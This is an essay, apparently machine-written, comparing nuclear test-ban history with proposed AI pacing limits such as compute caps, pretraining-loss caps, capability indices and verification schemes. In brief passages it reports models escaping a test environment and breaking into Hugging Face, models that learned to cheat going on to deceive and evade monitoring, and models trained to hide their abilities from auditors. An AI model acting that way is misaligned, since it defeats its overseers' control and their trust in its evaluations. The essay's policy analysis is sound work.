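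If a full ban had passed, cheating might not have been the main danger. Macmillan argued that one small test might escape notice, but that designers needed a series of tests to develop a warhead, and a series would arouse suspicion. Seaborg's *Office Diary* records that the British weapons scientist William Penney had studied what the Russians could achieve with secret underground tests and concluded that such tests could not change the strategic balance. Paul Nitze of the Pentagon replied that this depended on what "strategic balance" meant.

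China's first test, in October 1964, was a more serious threat. It would have given opponents of the ban in Washington and Moscow a reason to demand withdrawal after barely a year. If one side had broken the ban, the main punishment would have been the other side resuming tests, as the United States did when the Soviets ended the informal pause in 1961. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, that punishment is a weak basis for such a deep agreement.

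A full ban that survived could still have mattered a great deal. Waldegrave doubted this because the arms race had shifted from warheads to missiles and missile defences. But he also wrote that a new delivery system usually needs a new warhead, which nobody would trust without testing. If so, a full ban would also have slowed the competition in missiles, including the multiple-warhead missiles that the United States introduced around 1970.

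### If they had signed nothing

Without the LTBT, the United States might still have refrained from testing in the atmosphere, at least for a while. Kennedy had promised in June 1963 not to test there as long as others did not. According to the IAEA, 34 senators had proposed a resolution at the end of May urging a partial ban, and if Moscow refused, they wanted the United States to stop its atmospheric and underwater tests on its own.

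With an informal halt, Kennedy would not have needed to make the promises he made to win ratification. But the laboratories would have gone on testing underground, as they were already doing, and the end of fallout would have calmed the public much as the treaty did. Much of the substitution that critics blame on the LTBT could have happened without it. An informal halt would also have been easier to break, as governments had learned in 1961, and would have given other governments no written promise to quote in later decades.

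The critics' case is stronger if atmospheric testing would have continued without the partial ban, because fallout would have kept people angry and their anger might eventually have forced a full ban. But there would have been more fallout until then. The four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record according to Kimball and Boese, while public protest was near its height. A year later, Khrushchev refused to accept any inspections.

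## What an AI limit would measure: compute, loss and capability beside explosive yield

The 1974 treaty could limit nuclear testing without ending it because every explosion has a yield, so the negotiators only had to agree on a number of kilotons. A partial limit on AI needs a number too, but AI has no equally obvious quantity to cap. Many people in Washington and San Francisco now talk of "pacing" AI, or controlling how fast it develops. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice.

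Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math and programming problems, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. After training, users can let the model reason for longer before it answers, which takes more computing each time but does not change the model. A limit could apply to either training stage, to the reasoning before an answer, or to what the trained model can do.

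### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators liked this measure. For several years developers made most of their progress by enlarging pretraining, which took scarce chips and a lot of energy, and governments could track both. The size of a training run also roughly predicted the model's capability.

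The strictest detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run in advance; a new international agency can monitor it and order a pause |
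| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for any training after pretraining | Ban |

Reinforcement learning counts as training. Further work on any model older than the treaty falls under the lower limit of 10²³, so a developer could not keep improving an existing model at full scale. The draft describes its numbers as guesses and makes them easy to change. The agency's head could move a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the agency's 15-member council approved it. The 1974 yield cap had no such procedure and no schedule for lowering it.

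MIRI's notes on the training limits cite as precedents the Limited Test Ban Treaty, START I, which held each side to 6,000 deployed warheads, and the Washington naval treaty, which listed by name the ships to be scrapped. Elsewhere the notes cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But MIRI does not want to repeat the slow sequence of test bans. Its first note advises governments against taking smaller steps first, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

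MIRI's cap is also much stricter than the 1974 cap, which would have allowed most of the tests in the preceding years. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). MIRI would set the limit at a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes its cap closer in strictness to the one-kiloton limit that the House of Representatives voted for in 1986.

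McCandlish's disclosure also raised a problem for milder rules. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, it called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation. McCandlish now warned that a threshold at that level could miss some capable models, and said the company had recommended 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

He also said that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so an outsider who assumes ordinary efficiency will guess too high. American analysts overestimated Soviet yields in a similar way, by assuming that the rock in Kazakhstan was like the rock in Nevada. Developers know the true compute figures but normally keep them secret for competitive reasons.

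### How a fixed compute cap drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. A developer who always trains exactly at the cap then gets the benefit of

effective compute = cap × 6^(years since the cap was set)

If training becomes six times more efficient each year, then after two years a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft would do what now takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 36 times the cap. After about two years and seven months, it would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To offset these gains, the agency would have to divide the cap by six every year. After two years the cap would be 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, not far above the level at which the draft now starts to require reports.

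Weapon designers also kept learning under their cap, mainly about smaller warheads, but they could not use a 150-kiloton test in place of a much larger one. If the yield cap had weakened over time as a compute cap does, designers would have learned as much from a 150-kiloton test in 1978 as from a 5,400-kiloton test in 1976.

The sixfold figure may be too high for small training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a run at a fixed cap would have only three and a half times as much effective compute after two years, and it would take more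 than seven years before a run at MIRI's limit could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today.

One reason for the gap is that some improvements bring large gains only in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might reduce the compute needed for training by a tenth at 10²⁰ FLOP and by three quarters at 10²⁵. A low cap would keep developers from using such techniques at the scale where they help most. But MIRI's limit is 100,000 times the size of Patel and Han's runs, and they tested only published methods, so the drift under MIRI's limit would probably be faster than they found. MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better training methods, whereas no test ban restricted research into weapon design.

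Drift also makes the cap harder to police. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that frontier models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP were a problem for agreements that rely on watching large groups of chips, because smaller, unwatched groups might soon be enough to train such models. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had spoken only of "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

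### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p, then

loss = average of −ln(p) over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

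Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this number to compare models and set shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own figures. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that confidence in safety must constrain scaling. He also reported that OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

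Pachocki's limits would let developers go further each time their oversight improved, whereas governments meant each test ban to allow less testing than the one before, until none was allowed.

A cap on loss would largely avoid the drift that weakens a compute cap, because a developer who learns to reach the same loss with a sixth of the computation would still hit the cap at that loss. But a given loss is harder to interpret than a given yield. Doubling a yield always doubles the energy released, whereas nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when he saw OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him and notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly.

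Then, in February 2026, the loss began to fall about seven times as fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the AI evaluation organization METR, found that it had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since that February. Commenters disagreed about the reason. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining and was using two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the acceleration was an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubted this.

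OpenAI measures loss on a small set of its own code, and Anthropic uses different data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token.

This calibration problem looks easier than the one seismologists faced. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset and test every company's models on it. The third party would need access to the models as they were before reinforcement learning, and companies rarely release those versions.

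A developer could also cheat by making a capable model look weak. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. This kind of cheating is similar to decoupling, in which a nuclear tester makes a large explosion look small.

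### Loss against capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he did not want to base a limit on it alone.

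He compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates his figures, including these for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

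Kaplan named three drawbacks, as oaoage summarizes them:

- Loss does not show what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can change the number by arranging the training or the test differently.
- A cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

He proposed using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data on them with OpenAI and others. The second and third come much closer to the danger he wants to avoid, AI improving itself without human oversight. Yield was also an imperfect measure of danger, since the cap allowed many of the warheads that made multiple-warhead missiles so threatening.

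The index rests on a statistical method called item response theory. In its simplest form, a model of capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a shows how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model far above a test's difficulty gets nearly everything right, and so does an even better one, so testers constantly need harder tests. METR's researchers reported that it was becoming harder to measure the abilities most relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

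The score may also depend on how long the tester lets a model work. METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, and that this might explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while the capability indices did not. METR calls this a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the hypothesis is right, a treaty that capped capability would also have to fix how much compute the model may use during the test.

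Companies' own versions of the index create another calibration problem. Anthropic adds hundreds of mostly private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index. The difference is small for o3, which scores 147 on Epoch AI's version and 149 on Anthropic's.

Outsiders can test a released model, but some of the most important models are unreleased. Kaplan's data included three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last was clearly stronger than anything Anthropic had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of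 the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The US government likewise kept its most direct measurements of Soviet yields secret.

### What developers could do instead

The ban of 1963 left underground testing open, and each proposed AI cap would also leave something open.

Under a compute cap, developers could look for better algorithms and data, or let finished models reason for longer. MIRI's draft does not count this longer reasoning as training, because it leaves the model unchanged. But the draft would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, so the agency would at least know where most of this computing took place.

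Under a loss cap, developers could spend more on reinforcement learning, as they had already begun to do without one. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, but their loss is almost the same. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

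The shift could require a lot of compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each token in pretraining can teach a model up to about 16 bits of information, while reinforcement learning often provides a single reward signal after thousands of tokens. The shift could also be riskier. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, 极客慢生活 (2026) recounts a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

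Developers could also save up discoveries. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the time under a pretraining cap finding better ways to train. If someone then raised or broke the limit, progress could jump. The Soviet Union similarly used the testing pause of 1958 to 1961 to prepare in secret for the large series of atmospheric tests that ended it.

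A capability cap would leave fewer loopholes of this kind, because it applies to an ability however the developer produced it. But a developer could train a model to hide its abilities. Auditors might then need to train it further to bring them out, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for a loss cap.

Another approach is to cap research effort. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In their example of a company's accounts, that share starts at 64 percent. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Auditors would have to check the accounts, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on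 research inputs needs such audits.

If a limit covered only capabilities work, companies would have a reason to relabel that work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that matters (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but they want to leave room for safety research. The negotiators of 1976 had a similar problem with peaceful explosions and solved it by setting the same limit for them as for weapon tests.

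### Why some people still want a cap

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections to Pachocki's proposal and still support it. They think saved-up progress makes a cap harmful only if the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the delay, and that developers could avoid a jump by raising the limit gradually. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating and improve the rules over time. They see the neglect of reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits, and they would also restrict research into better pretraining methods.

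They admit that a weak limit could prevent a better one, but think the benefit of having a real standard to build on would probably outweigh this risk. Supporters of the 150-kiloton cap had also hoped to tighten it in stages, but the limit never changed. A cap on loss could also stay fixed, and it would then restrain developers less and less as they improved reinforcement learning.

AI developers have at least begun sharing data sooner than the nuclear powers did. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other, before they had agreed on any limit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their yield cap in 1974 but did not exchange the yields of past tests until 1988.

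## Checking, membership and the order of steps in proposed AI agreements

By December 2026 the proposed steps toward limiting frontier AI ranged from a hotline between two governments to a treaty that would halt large training runs. The only step that both the United States and China have accepted is the hotline and its accompanying talks, which do not limit AI development.

### From a hotline to a treaty

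Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed the hotline to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American export controls on AI chips. Later that week President Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to start a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

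Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls these confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement.

Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides still had to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens if a government conceals an incident.

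A first session on AI took place as part of the September trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November". It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24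 November, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as planned for that month.

A somewhat larger step is to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in the autumn of 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to it on its own and has begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House has recommended similar steps to the whole industry. So far this binds only companies that volunteer, and they can later withdraw.

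On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 of the companies' own staff, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, so the statement binds nobody (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

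Amodei's two essays go further. The first set out three steps: embedded evaluators, joint work by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety while keeping the chip export controls. The second outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and would control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

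A similar draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer. Transformer, an AI policy publication, describes it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would bind companies under American law but would not apply to a laboratory in China.

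MIRI's draft treaty proposes the largest step, a ban on large training runs. It would bind member governments and, through them, anyone with more than a small cluster of advanced chips.

| Step | Whom it would bind | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | The US and Chinese governments | Whether a government reported a serious incident |
| Voluntary evaluators | Companies that agree | Whether the evaluators see what employees see |
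| SAFE AI Act | Developers under US law | How fast models improve, including unreleased ones |
| Treaty on training runs | Member states and owners of large chip clusters | Where the chips are and what they compute |

### Checking without a signal

Seismometers in Norway could record even a small Soviet test without Moscow's permission. A training run produces no such signal. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power lines, but the same chips are used both to train models and to run them for customers, and the two uses may look alike from outside.

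The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 needed no inspectors, because each party could monitor the air, the sea and space with its own instruments. An AI treaty has no starting point that is as easy to verify. Even a modest cap on training would need the kind of access that Khrushchev refused in 1963 and that his successors accepted only gradually. Under the terms discussed in the late 1970s, a request for an inspection would have started from a suspicious seismic event, whereas an AI inspector might have no comparable event to investigate.

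*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods and sorts them by how much consent they need. A government can use some methods, such as studying satellite images, energy use and customs records, without the suspected country's permission. Others require visits to data centres, chip factories or developers. The rest depend on chips that report where they are or what they are doing. The paper lists ways to evade each method. The methods that need no permission are mainly useful for finding hidden data centres and reveal much less about what a known data centre is computing.

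Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check the computing itself:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory.
- The developer keeps records of every training run, so that an inspector can later confirm that the snapshots came from a run that followed the rules.
- Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can gather a large number of them in secret.

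Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors examine n chips at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a run used 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that every chip used in the run keeps evidence of it and every chip is on the inspectors' list. A hidden stockpile of chips would defeat the inspection, much as a second tunnel could defeat a visit to a declared test site. Shavit also leaves open the hard technical problem of how a developer can prove that a particular training run produced a particular model.

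Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are fairly hopeful about checking compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one layer fails, another might still catch a violation. But they acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse by whoever runs it.

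A country can also use chips located abroad. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres outside China, a practice the US government moved to restrict in November, according to AsiaOne. An inspector who counted only the chips in China would have missed this rented computing power.

Evaluators inside companies avoid some of these difficulties because they can ask the staff what a cluster is doing. But they have trouble sharing what they learn, as METR did after it examined Anthropic's research. METR's published conclusions may be enough for an American reader who trusts it, but a Chinese official deciding whether to hold back a Chinese laboratory would have reason to want more. An American official would want the same from China.

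The private seismic stations of 1986 are somewhat encouraging here, because scientists could share the recordings without revealing how a bomb worked. AI verification needs a similar measurement, one that shows whether a rule was kept without revealing how to build the model. Shavit designed his scheme with that aim.

### Who has to join

The 1963 treaty worked fairly well without France and China, because the three countries that founded it had done most of the atmospheric testing. A similar AI agreement would need only the United States and China, where a few companies build most of the strongest models.

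A small membership is less secure for AI, because countries outside the agreement would keep catching up. Suppose an outsider has a tenth of the computing of the leading developers. If training becomes six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the outsider can match today's leaders after

log(10) / log(6) ≈ 1.3 years

At the slower rate of 1.9 times a year, which fits Patel and Han's small training runs, it would take about three and a half years. Both figures assume that the outsider gets the same improvements as everyone else, for example from published research. France had no similar sixfold yearly gain in what it learned from its atmospheric tests. A two-country AI agreement could therefore start quickly, but its members would soon have to bring in other countries or limit the chips that outsiders could buy.

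The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. A similar rule for AI might list every country with large data centres or advanced chip factories. Each would then have a veto, including any that hoped to gain by waiting. The test ban has still not entered into force after thirty years. If an AI treaty were delayed by even three years, its thresholds might well apply to models that no longer mattered.

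The worry behind the 1996 rule is still reasonable. Russia, China and Britain did not want to bind themselves while India stayed free to test, and neither the United States nor China wants to slow down alone on AI. Requiring both to join before the limits take effect would address most of that worry without giving dozens of other countries a veto. The agreement could also set a date for the two to review whether other countries were catching up, with a right to suspend the limits if they were.

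Even two members may want incompatible things. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, to give Beijing a reason to accept mutual limits. Bessent, by contrast, treats the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The form of the limit affects which country it suits. Slowing both countries by the same proportion suits Washington because the gap between them persists. A common ceiling suits Beijing because the leader stops first and the follower catches up.

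The yield cap of 1974 avoided most of this conflict because both countries had already finished developing their largest warheads. No AI developer has finished developing its most capable models. Trump has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. For now, a treaty with many members has even less American support than a treaty between two countries.

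A limit that binds only companies would be easier to start. But specialists told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down by itself, because less cautious rivals would get ahead. A group of companies would face the same problem if any rival stayed out. American law could hold all domestic companies to the same rule, but Congress would then have to consider competition from China.

### What experts could prepare now

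The seismologists who met in Geneva from 1976 had almost twenty years to try out a monitoring network before diplomats needed it. They had no power to negotiate, which probably helped the group survive the years when governments were not interested in a treaty.

AI experts cannot count on having twenty years, but they could begin some of the same work before governments agree on a limit. The two governments could run drills with invented incidents on the incident channel to see whether they classify them the same way. Laboratories could build the monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues describe and pay rival teams to try to defeat them. A country with a few large data centres could volunteer one for a trial inspection, in which one team hides a forbidden training run and another looks for it. The test-ban inspectors in Namibia rehearsed in a similar way. Sweden's role suggests that the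 host country need not be a leading AI power.

Bessent has said he expects the US-China dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. This could grow into joint work on measurement, though he announced no body to carry it out. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new initiative that also favours acting early. Its organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices narrow the options.

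An AI agreement would also do better to have its standing body start work before the agreement enters into force, as the test-ban organization in Vienna did. The commission for the peaceful explosions treaty, by contrast, had to wait fourteen years for that treaty to enter into force. The emergency powers that MIRI's draft gives the head of its agency would let the agency act faster, but governments may be unwilling to give one official so much power over their leading companies.

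Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months. This delay would give AI companies an incentive to finish their most ambitious training runs early, as the weapons laboratories finished their large tests before the yield cap applied. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the companies would also get about fifteen times as much from each unit of computing by the time the measures took effect.

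### A first step, or cover for a race

Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step. Because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, he wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. 玉渊谭天 makes a more practical case for beginning with incidents, arguing that without reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. The account also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that California could move first, build trust and develop rules that others could adopt later.

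MIRI rejects this order and wants governments to skip the smaller steps. If a dangerous system may be only a few years away, a sequence that takes ten years to reach a real limit is too slow, even if every step succeeds.

Others suspect that partial commitments help companies go on racing. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) criticised developers' earlier promises to add safeguards as their models became stronger. He thought the approach understated the risks and let companies oversell what they were doing. Amodei's proposals are stricter, since he wants a law with speed limits and outside evaluators. But he admits to a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, because leading the field gives the company more influence over its rivals' safety practices while also accelerating the field.

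A small step can replace a larger one even if everyone involved is sincere. Warnke supported the 150-kiloton cap expecting a full ban to follow, while some of President Reagan's officials hoped that work on verifying the same cap would delay or prevent one. Observers cannot infer these aims from the measures alone.

The small AI steps differ in how much they could hinder a stricter limit later. A hotline is unlikely to satisfy anyone who wants a limit on AI, and it gives developers no new permission. Evaluators produce knowledge that a later limit would need. A generous speed limit carries more risk, because companies could present compliance as proof of care, as governments did with the yield cap. The draft law would be safer if it specified the evidence or date that would trigger a tighter limit. Neither the 1963 treaty nor the 1974 cap contained such a trigger.

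### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some of the specialists Nolan cites want an AI agreement like those for nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual limits. Afina and Lewis (2023), of Chatham House in London, reject this approach in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and trace uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it. This objection is stronger against controls on finished models than against limits on training, which still needs many physical chips.

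The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also object to the goal. They argue that governments cannot keep capable AI in a few hands, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They think trying would also leave society brittle, and they would rather strengthen its defences against misuse. The falling cost is a serious problem for any fixed cap, but it does not rule out a temporary limit on the few developers at the frontier, where a single model still takes enormous resources.

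Lonergan uses the Cold War history of confidence-building measures to judge the US-China channel, but warns that both the technology and the rivalry are different now. MIRI cites the 1963 treaty, but none of the AI proposals contains the parallels with the 44 states of 1996, the Geneva experts and the private seismic stations, which come from the test-ban history.

Money may be the largest difference. By 1976 the United States had almost given up on peaceful nuclear explosions, so it lost little by putting them under the same cap as weapon tests. AI companies earn income from the kind of models that a limit would restrict.
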